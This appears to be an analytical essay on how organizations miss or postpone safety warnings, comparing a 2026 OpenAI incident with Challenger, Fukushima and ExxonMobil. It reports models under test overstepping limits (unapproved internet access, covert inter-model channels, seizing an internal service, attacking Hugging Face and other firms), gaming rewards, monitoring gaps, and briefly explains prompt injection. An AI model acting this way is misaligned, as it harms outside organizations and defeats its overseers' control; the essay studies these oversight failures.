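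A manager can also respond to the messenger's conduct instead of the warning. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. According to Yang, OpenAI first objected to how Hacktron had done its testing, but OpenAI's head of information security later apologized and the company paid a $6,500 reward.

OpenAI apparently did little for years about staff complaints over how it protected its secrets, then took a substantial step in 2026. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, five people familiar with the matter say that employees raised concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of them thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and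 that its recent actions show it identifying risks and responding decisively. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

A manager may have good reasons for not acting on a warning, but an employee who never learns those reasons may conclude that speaking up is futile. An unanswered warning therefore makes the next one less likely, the feedback loop that Morrison and Milliken described.

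### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew that models under test had worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but its staff had been receiving signals for weeks by then. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a summary the company published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first row comes from a New York Times article of 29 September, which Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

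| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who held it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | E-mails saying that the company was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models | Two employees, then top executives | The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could come out on time |
| Late May | Unapproved messages and internet access by models under test | An internal team | Watched it happen, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what it meant |
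| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that models had taken control of an internal service | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline, repaired it and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had attacked it | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Asked the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
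| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Incident responders | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, so OpenAI discovered its role about a week after the attack ended. The discovery was partly luck. The 19 July alert was about a separate intrusion by models into OpenAI's own systems, and responders connected OpenAI to the attack when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating that intrusion.

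Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behavior with the evaluation group METR, says confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its work. The outside investigators faced other limits as well.

Of these warnings, the e-mails reached the most senior people and came closest to identifying the weakness that mattered. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that the company carefully monitored its models on its internal coding platform, but that models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI confirms that it had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and that it used them on many training runs and most internal coding but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. Executives who looked into the complaint could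 therefore have learned that the company already had monitors it could extend to evaluations.

Managers heard the warning but did not act on it, citing production pressure, the push to keep to a schedule or stay ahead of rivals. The two employees say that no additional security measures followed. If so, the executives disregarded the warning. The New York Times saw the messages, so the exchange is better documented than its consequences. In the DoNews summary, two employees also say that colleagues kept raising such concerns for months, and that the company ignored them or moved very slowly. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but conceded that it needed to improve faster.

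The late-May signal is harder to explain. The team had seen models get internet access that the company had disallowed, so it could have known that at least one restriction had failed. It might still have taken this for a configuration error. OpenAI allowed some training runs to use the internet and trained some models to work together, so neither behavior was strange in itself.

Structural secrecy fits best, because the observation existed inside the company but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who needed it six weeks later. Fear or reluctance could have produced the same result, and the published chronology cannot rule them out. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff, counts against fear. They say that until their dismissal employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly.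 Reluctance alone also cannot explain the later signals, because software generated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and reluctance could only have affected what people did with them.

On 27 June the on-call staff had more evidence than the team in May. They had worked out that models in a hacking test were communicating through an improvised channel and using it to move through the network. They could also have found a more serious problem, since models had gained administrator access to an internal service the day before, as OpenAI's later investigation showed. Their advice that the test need not stop is a clear example of uncertainty absorption, because anyone who heard only that reassuring advice would have had no reason to ask about the disturbing facts behind it. On the response scale, the staff disregarded the warning, though they investigated it first.

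The response on 5 July was much stronger. Responders found the administrator-level takeover, shut down the affected service, revoked credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. But they treated the event mainly as a software flaw. The way the models had been cooperating suggested that they would look for another one, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not understand this at the time. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet the next day.

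Of the ways warnings are lost, structural secrecy best explains this case. Staff elsewhere in the company had the missing information, in one case for about six weeks. The information had to pass between people who study models' behavior and people who defend networks, as well as up the hierarchy, so the simple picture of five levels does not quite fit. OpenAI concluded that such model behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

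OpenAI may have lost a few more days to the same gap in mid-July. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI had no obvious reason to suspect itself, but someone who knew that its models had already reached the internet in May and broken into an internal service in June would have had a reason to check.

### Which signals would have looked alarming at the time

OpenAI assessed these signals differently in a technical report and a summary published on the same day. In the report it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary it wrote that they "should have". With "should have", OpenAI admitted a failure, though still one judged in hindsight, whereas "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI also wrote in the summary that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them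 contributed to the incident. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

The appeal to hindsight has some merit. The employee who spoke to Booth said that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while", and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If models often got out of their test environments and nothing serious followed, one more escape would not have stood out, though that doesn't settle whether anyone should have been reassured. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, took a harsher view of what OpenAI could have known. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that analyzing records of what agents do sounds like "101 of agent monitoring". He was the injured party, but OpenAI's own use of such monitoring elsewhere supports him.

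Someone should have reported the late-May signal to the security team, even though it probably would not have looked like the start of an attack on another company. Reporting it would have taken almost no effort.

The responders should have found the signal of 27 June alarming even without hindsight, because they had already diagnosed it correctly. Their best defense is that they expected to see hacking, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. But the test was meant to stay inside a closed environment, and the activity had spread beyond it.

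The cost-loss rule may explain how reasonable people could have let the test run. Suppose that stopping it for a few days would have cost $500,000 and halved the possible loss. If the responders had considered an attack on another company, with a loss of $50 million, they should have stopped the test at any probability above 2%. If they thought that only some of OpenAI's own test machines were at risk, with a loss of $1 million, stopping would have saved no more than it cost, even if the loss were certain. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision could have depended on whether anyone considered a victim outside the company.

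The scale of the repairs shows that everyone involved found the events of 5 July alarming. The decision to restart two days later was questionable. It was defensible if leaders knew only about one flaw, which staff had since fixed, but would have been hard to defend if they also knew about the signals from May and June. OpenAI says its leaders did not have that fuller picture.

The employees' e-mails asked for better monitoring of powerful models during tests for dangerous abilities. The e-mails did not predict an attack, and executives receive many requests for more caution, but the reason for such monitoring was clear without a specific forecast. The reply about the schedule did not address whether the monitoring was adequate. If the executives gave no other response, they did not reject the warning on substance in Ikani's sense.

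OpenAI responded differently to problems with another model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it paused internal access to that model after seeing new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, these failures appeared during a limited rollout that the company was monitoring. The company then studied them, added new tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and restored restricted access. Company-wide attitudes were the same in both cases, so the difference in monitoring looks important, though the models and circumstances also differed.

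After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Such rules could have helped in May, June and early July, when the information stayed with the wrong people or was passed on without making clear why it mattered. They would have helped less with the two employees' warning, which had already reached the company's top leaders.

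Those employees wanted better monitoring, and OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This partly supports their judgment, but the estimate overstates how well any system available in the spring would have worked, because OpenAI has since tuned its monitors to the behavior it found in the investigation. Someone would also have had to decide whether to stop the test after an earlier alert. On 27 June, the staff on call had received an alert, traced it to the right cause and let the test continue.

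## How repeated anomalies come to be treated as normal

The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on 27 June may have been used to alerts of that kind. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan described how such familiarity builds up through "normalization of deviance". People accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed it, then judge the next anomaly by the looser standard. Vaughan's case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

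### The O-rings before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of four steel cases filled with fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup to the first. According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

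| Date | What engineers saw | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing | Thiokol doubted that this mattered and planned no tests to settle it |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Nobody reported it at NASA's top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring could stop sealing as pressure rose | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
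| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints on one flight | They calculated that the damage could not get deep enough to matter, and cleared the next flight |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed a main ring and heat had marked its backup | Flights continued |
| April 1985 | Gas had eroded a backup ring, so the main ring had failed | NASA put a formal constraint on launches in July, but a manager waived it for each flight |

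Some engineers objected from the start. Leon Ray, at NASA's Marshall center, wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for the head of the center's rocket motor branch to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

The 1984 calculation shows how the standard loosened. Thiokol estimated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA and Thiokol treated the difference as a safety margin. The calculation was real engineering, but it replaced a standard of no damage with one that allowed a good deal of it, and it covered only the kind of damage that the engineers thought they understood.

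Damage also became more common. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights before the accident. By my count from the Commission's table, seals showed erosion, soot or heat marks on two of the first eight of these flights and on 12 of the last 15. Engineers plausibly blamed the higher air pressure NASA had begun using to check the joints for leaks, which seemed to blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Having an explanation probably made the next flight easier to justify, but the damage continued. NASA's headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals in April 1984 and received the final answer in August 1985. The shuttle flew nine times in between.

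On the day before Challenger's launch, the Thiokol manager Allan McDonald heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) by morning. He later told Retro Report that he had worried whether the O-rings would work in such cold. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in a teleconference with NASA that evening. They had to show that launching was dangerous, although normally those who want to launch have to show that it is safe. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring expert, later told a NASA historian that he could not quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness", according to Vice. Thiokol's executives and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center rejected the advice to delay.

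The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Gas had damaged or marked the rings between the cases on all four of the coldest flights, when the joints were at 53 to 63°F, but on only three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 1 in 253. This calculation benefits from hindsight because it counts only damage to the type of joint that later failed. A skeptic could also have pointed to three ground tests at 40 to 49°F that left the rings unmarked. But Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, well below the temperature in any of those flights or tests, which was itself a reason to wait.

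### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

Many people concluded that NASA's managers knew the danger and launched anyway. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers violate a safety norm when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The Rogers Commission's findings partly supported it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that the joints were hazardous and that the managers responsible, at both Thiokol and Marshall, either knew this or ought to have.

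Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces a passage in which Vaughan disagrees that anyone was playing "Russian roulette". Vaughan writes that both engineers and managers believed it was safe to fly, because they had analyzed the damage and later missions had succeeded. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

The waiver of March 1983 is some of the better evidence that NASA was gambling. NASA approved it less than a week before a launch, and two officials indicated to the Commission that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead. L. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this and said that people in the program thought the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Other testimony supports him. Several managers thought the backup ring would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly, and some documents still listed the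 joint as having a backup long after NASA had reclassified it.

On the whole, the record fits Vaughan's account better. People who thought they were gambling would have had little reason to keep believing in the backup ring. But a sincere belief can still be poorly founded. The managers wanted to keep to their schedule, and they accepted a laboratory margin of five thousandths of an inch while asking Boisjoly for numbers he didn't have. That looks like the double standard Kunda described. Which account is right also affects the remedy, because the threat of punishment may deter someone who knowingly takes a risk but does little to deter someone who believes the work is safe and has paperwork to support that belief.

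### How little a clean record proves

Since earlier successes helped to persuade people, it is worth asking how much 24 safe flights could show. Let p be the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight, and suppose that it is the same every time and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

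(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.883

p ≈ 0.117

The 95% upper bound on the loss rate is therefore about 12%, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. The true rate may have been lower, but the record could not rule out a rate almost that high. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%. In general, n successes without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

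NASA also had experience with an older rocket, the Titan, which had a similar joint. An engineer told NASA in 1984 that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate per joint. The shuttle's boosters had six such joints together, so even a record that good would have been consistent with a loss rate of up to 1.8% per flight. The engineer thought the shuttle's joints were more likely to fail than the Titan's.

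The bound holds only if conditions stay the same, and a launch at 31°F did not match the conditions of the 24 before it. The bound also gives every safe flight equal weight, whether the rings came back intact or burned. An engineer who had seen the burned rings had reason to estimate a higher risk than the record of safe flights alone would support.

### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The lack of harm is mildly reassuring, but something still went wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks a flaw causes a disaster in either 1% or 10% of runs, and considers both rates equally likely, for an average estimate of 5.5%. After one uneventful run, the engineer should lower that estimate only to 5.3%. If the run was a near miss, and near misses are twice as likely when the flaw is the more dangerous one, the engineer should raise it to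 7%.

People tend to treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants apparently mistook the manager's luck for skill, rating the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

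In a second set of studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that those who knew felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely, so a reasonably lowered estimate of the danger may not justify their choice. If that is right, an organization could ask its staff every month for the probability of failure, get the same figure each time, and still take more and more risk.

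Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise describes a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which risk experts and members of the public chose whether to buy flood insurance. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less. PsyPost reports that in another team's study, 142 pilots read fictional accounts of flights into doubtful weather and treated close calls much like safe flights.

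The effect of a near miss depends, however, on how people interpret it. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes another paper by the three researchers, who found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern is less regular outside the laboratory. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites research on two hurricanes in 1996, which found no "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina after the first storm missed the state.

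### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift as NASA. They draw four mechanisms from the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find all four in AI development.

Production pressure comes from competition among a few companies and between the United States and China. It has arguably already reversed the burden of proof, so that people arguing for caution, rather than those arguing for speed, have to prove their case. OpenAI's executives, for example, told two worried employees that testing had to move fast. False assurance from success arises when a model passes its tests and goes into use without a catastrophe, and people conclude that both the model and the tests are sound. The next, more capable model is then held to a standard set partly by its predecessor's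 luck. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI models than it was for the space shuttle, because each new model is a different machine and the old one's record may not carry over.

Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information, and people who find a problem may lack the authority to stop a release. The fourth mechanism is weakened oversight. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

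The parallel with Boeing is a loose one, because oversight of aviation had weakened over decades of cooperation, whereas oversight of frontier AI was never strong and in 2026 was in some respects growing. The idea of deviance is also hard to apply to AI, because it requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had written rules for its seals, but many AI practices have no settled standard, and Barkett and colleagues worry that whatever companies happen to do will become the standard. Failing to set a norm is a different problem from letting one erode, though it may be just as dangerous.

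They write that the conditions they describe are consistent with normalization, but that "consistency is not proof". The resignations of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies could also come from organizations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that the pattern of policy revisions over time might help distinguish between these explanations. They concede that people in AI are far more aware of such dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

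Another problem is that all three of their cases ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. As evidence that the process is general, they also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of it in every industry examined, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. But if it is present even in industries that seldom have disasters, finding it in an AI company does little to show how likely a disaster is there.

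### Prompt injection as a tolerated flaw

In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail, and an AI agent that reads the text may follow them as if its user had given them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the industry has normalized this. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his core argument that companies let models take consequential actions based on untrusted text, although the models do not reliably follow their proper instructions. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or drop human checks. In Rehberger's view, they mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for proof that their systems are secure.

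This is closer to the O-ring case than many of the examples in Barkett and colleagues' paper, since it involves a known flaw, an older standard (a person approves important actions) and a gradual departure from that standard. In one respect, past success is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the shuttle. The bound on the shuttle's loss rate assumed that the danger was the same on every flight, but attackers choose when to act, and they have more reason to act once agents control money or private data. A year with few attacks may mean only that agents did not yet control much worth stealing.

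Tolerating the flaw could also be a sensible decision. If an agent can only draft messages for someone to read, a successful attack may do little harm, and the cost-loss rule would not justify an expensive precaution. Telling whether a company made such a decision or fell into a habit requires knowing why it removed a human check. It might have tested the agent against determined attackers and found the remaining risk acceptable, or it might have just gone a few months without trouble. Willison worries that nobody will care about the flaw until it causes enough economic harm to make headlines. Dillon and Tinsley's results on how people treat near misses give this prediction some support.

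### Models that reached real systems during tests

Between July and October 2026, several companies disclosed that models under test had acted on outsiders' real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases, which the company found by searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The models were told in their prompt that their hacking exercises were sealed off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the exercises connected. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

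Four developers had similar failures within a few months, which suggests that the cause was a shared practice more than any one firm's culture. The companies were testing models' hacking ability, often with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and were relying heavily on the test environment to contain the models. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely depended on that single layer of defense. In these accounts, it has described its response in more detail than Meta or Google, so its record is more useful for judging whether a company was learning from the problem or getting used to it.

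There are signs of both before July. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and repaired those before using them again. No disaster had forced it to take these steps. But the company also says that some human reviewers dismissed correct alarms about faulty environments as false positives, which kept those environments in training for longer. Its earlier reports had also described the two model behaviors it later blamed for the July cases: a tendency to explain away unwelcome evidence and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. As with the O-rings, people had seen the problem, written it down and carried on, although they were also working to reduce it.

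The first of the three cases dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed it for about three months. Such events are easy to miss. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into an outside organization's systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team that watched 10,000 runs would have had a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (The true odds are less tidy, because four of the six runs came from the same exercise.)

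On the response scale, Anthropic acted on the warning in July. It stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it first saw signs of the problem, and within four days it had notified the testing partner and the affected organizations it could reach. By the time it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) a month later, it had built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, moved risky tests to stronger isolation and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that their environments are sealed, and to tell models which actions are forbidden instead of assuring them that those actions are impossible.

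Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' behavior. In August it blamed both. NASA had found a reason to accept more damage each time it reexamined the rings, whereas Anthropic arrived at a less comfortable explanation the second time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed, then extended the search to 481 million transcripts without finding another. Anthropic also signed an agreement that gave the evaluation group METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation.

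Two facts make Anthropic's response less impressive. A rival's accident, not Anthropic's own monitoring, prompted the company to start looking. It had also resumed its hacking evaluations by the end of August, while it was still investigating why the models had behaved as they did. NASA, too, kept flying while it studied the rings, but Anthropic had first added new barriers that made a repeat of the same behavior less likely to reach anyone outside.

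On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. This was the fourth month of disclosures, but the dates of the incidents are better evidence of whether Anthropic can stop the problem than the dates of the announcements. A company that searches harder will find more, and at least one of these actions took place in July, before most of the new controls existed. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. People who had become used to such events would more likely have taken the minimal impact as a reason to carry on.

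## How asking for more evidence postpones a decision

An organization can put off acting on a warning by agreeing that the matter is serious and asking for a study. This is harder to criticize than a refusal, because the evidence is nearly always incomplete and more of it sometimes prevents an expensive mistake.

### When a study is worth waiting for

Waiting for a study makes sense only if the result could change the decision and will arrive before the harm does. The first condition rules out more studies than one might expect. The company in the earlier example should delay its model if the probability of a loss exceeds 4%. Suppose it now estimates that probability at 20%, and even the most reassuring result would lower the estimate only to 8%. The company should then delay the model whatever the study finds, so it may as well decide now.

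As for the second condition, one can work out what a wait costs. Suppose that a harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, that a measure costing C would prevent it completely, and that the loss would be 100 times C. A year without the measure then costs, on average,

0.01 × 100C = C,

which is the full price of prevention. Suppose also that a year-long study has a 40% chance of showing that the measure is unnecessary. In that case the organization saves C, so the study is worth 0.4C on average, and less if it costs money or could be wrong. Waiting for it costs two and a half times what it saves.

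More generally, let h be the yearly chance of the harm, T the length of the study in years, L the loss, r the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, and q the chance that the study shows the measure to be unnecessary. Waiting pays only if

q × C > h × T × L × r.

In the example, the two sides are equal when T is 0.4, so the same study would be worth waiting for if it took less than about five months. Waiting also looks better when the measure would be hard to undo, because C then includes whatever the organization permanently gives up.

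Temporary protection can make waiting for a study cheaper than acting at once. Suppose acting at once costs C. Waiting unprotected costs C in expected losses, plus 0.6C for the 60% chance of having to pay for the measure anyway, or 1.6C in all. If a stopgap costing 0.1C removes 80% of the danger while the study runs, waiting costs 0.1C for the stopgap, 0.2C in expected losses and the same 0.6C for the measure, or 0.9C in all. An organization that asks for a study and does nothing else should therefore be able to explain why no temporary protection was worth having.

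Studies also tend to end by recommending further studies, so an organization can wait ten years, one year at a time, without ever deciding to wait that long. Over those ten years, the chance of the harm is 9.6%.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2002, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) checked the tsunami risk at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that gave a water level of 5.4 to 5.7 meters. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), it raised pumps and made buildings more watertight in response. Later that year, a government research body concluded that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeastern coast. It put the chance of one of magnitude 8.2 at 20% within 30 years, according to the Association for the Study of Failure, a Japanese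 group that analyzes accidents. When TEPCO's staff next estimated the tsunami risk at the plant, in the spring of 2008, they applied that forecast and found that the water could reach 15.7 meters.

They presented the result in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then a deputy general manager on the company's nuclear side. TEPCO then asked the civil engineers' society to review how it modeled tsunamis, according to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. On the response scale, this counts as postponing action on the warning. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of roughly the estimated height flooded the plant and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

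TEPCO said in its defense that it had never regarded the figure as a forecast. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman calls it a trial analysis based on severe assumptions "without reasonable wave source models". No such tsunami was on record off Fukushima, so the staff had used one that struck farther north in 1896. TEPCO added that an outside expert had wanted more surveys before anyone applied another precedent, a ninth-century tsunami, to the plant.

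The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki rejects this defense in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波* (2017; roughly, "The giant tsunami left out of damage assumptions although it had been predicted"). He argues that the government forecast was sound and that the state's mistakes in handling it led to the disaster. Shimazaki had chaired the panel that produced the forecast, so he also had a stake in whether it was sound.

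Shareholders suing TEPCO produced an internal paper that called better defenses "inevitable", according to *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'*, a 2015 news report. Executives had discussed the paper at Fukushima about three months after the estimate. If TEPCO's staff believed better defenses were inevitable, the study could affect only how large those defenses would be. TEPCO told the court it would be wrong to conclude that the estimate would have led the company to improve them.

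Japanese courts later disagreed about whether TEPCO could have foreseen the tsunami. In March 2017 the Maebashi District Court held that it could have, and found both the company and the state liable to people who had fled the area. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence, because it did not consider the government forecast reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. In July 2022 different judges of the same court, ruling in the shareholders' suit, found the forecast credible and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, then nearly $100 billion. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and the other surviving defendant, and in June the Tokyo High Court reversed the 2022 judgment.

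The two Tokyo trial judgments conflict less than they seem to. The criminal court was considering a shutdown, which is very expensive, and under the cost-loss rule a more expensive measure needs a higher probability of harm to justify it. The judges in the shareholders' case were considering cheaper steps, such as watertight doors. They accepted that it was reasonable to ask the engineers for a review, but faulted the executives for taking no precautions while they waited for it.

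The formula above gives a rough estimate of what the wait cost. A 20% chance in 30 years is about 0.74% a year. Only some of those earthquakes would have sent such a wave to Fukushima. If a quarter of them would have, the risk was about 0.19% a year, or 0.5% over the two and three-quarter years from June 2008 to March 2011. With a loss of ¥13.3 trillion, the expected cost of waiting was about ¥68 billion. If the review had an even chance of showing that new defenses were unnecessary, waiting was worthwhile only if those defenses would have cost more than ¥136 billion. A large sea wall might conceivably have cost that much, but watertight doors and backup power on higher ground almost certainly would not have.

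The size of the loss is known from hindsight, though in 2008 anyone at TEPCO could have guessed that flooding a nuclear plant would be ruinous. A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the defenses would have been ready at once and would have worked. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court cleared the state of liability, reasoning that the real tsunami was larger than the estimated one and came from a wider range of directions, so a wall built to the estimate would probably not have kept it out. But protection was possible in principle, since the Onagawa nuclear plant, farther north, was hit by a tsunami of about the same height and was almost undamaged.

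### ExxonMobil's forecasts and its public doubts

TEPCO could say that it did not trust its own estimate, but the oil company ExxonMobil had forecasts as good as anyone's. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

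The researchers also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no change. After they adjusted for differences between expected and actual carbon dioxide levels, the company's projections averaged 75%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 28% and 81% on the same basis.

Meanwhile Exxon told the public that the science was unsettled. Supran, quoted by the Potsdam Institute in *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), says the company exaggerated uncertainties, criticized climate models and feigned ignorance about when human-caused warming would become measurable. An ExxonMobil spokesman replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. The company also pointed to a 2019 judgment in which a New York court cleared it, under securities law, of misleading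 investors about the costs of climate regulation. The judge wrote that the ruling did not absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence against ExxonMobil than they appear, because nobody in 1982 could know which projections would prove accurate. A company may sincerely doubt its own scientists, and ExxonMobil's had published some of this work in journals, where rivals and governments could read it. The stronger evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. Supran and colleagues found that the company described considerably more uncertainty in public than its scientists reported at the time, which on the response scale counts as weakening a warning while passing it on.

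The delay also affected governments' decisions about restricting fossil fuels more than it affected ExxonMobil's own decisions. The company would have borne much of the cost of acting early but only a small part of the loss from acting late, so paying for further research made sense for it at almost any price.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

Governments face the same choice over AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned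 that waiting could even make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities rose suddenly. It also described two ways to ease the dilemma: agreeing in advance on safeguards that new evidence of danger will trigger, and requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

The report's own schedule illustrates the difficulty. The 2026 edition, released in February, covers research published before December 2025 and states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On 8 May, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, based on tasks it completed 80% of the time. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but a policymaker relying on the February figure had outdated information within three months. Bengio, Clare and Carina Prunkl had already said in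 *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that one report a year was not enough, and they began publishing updates between editions.

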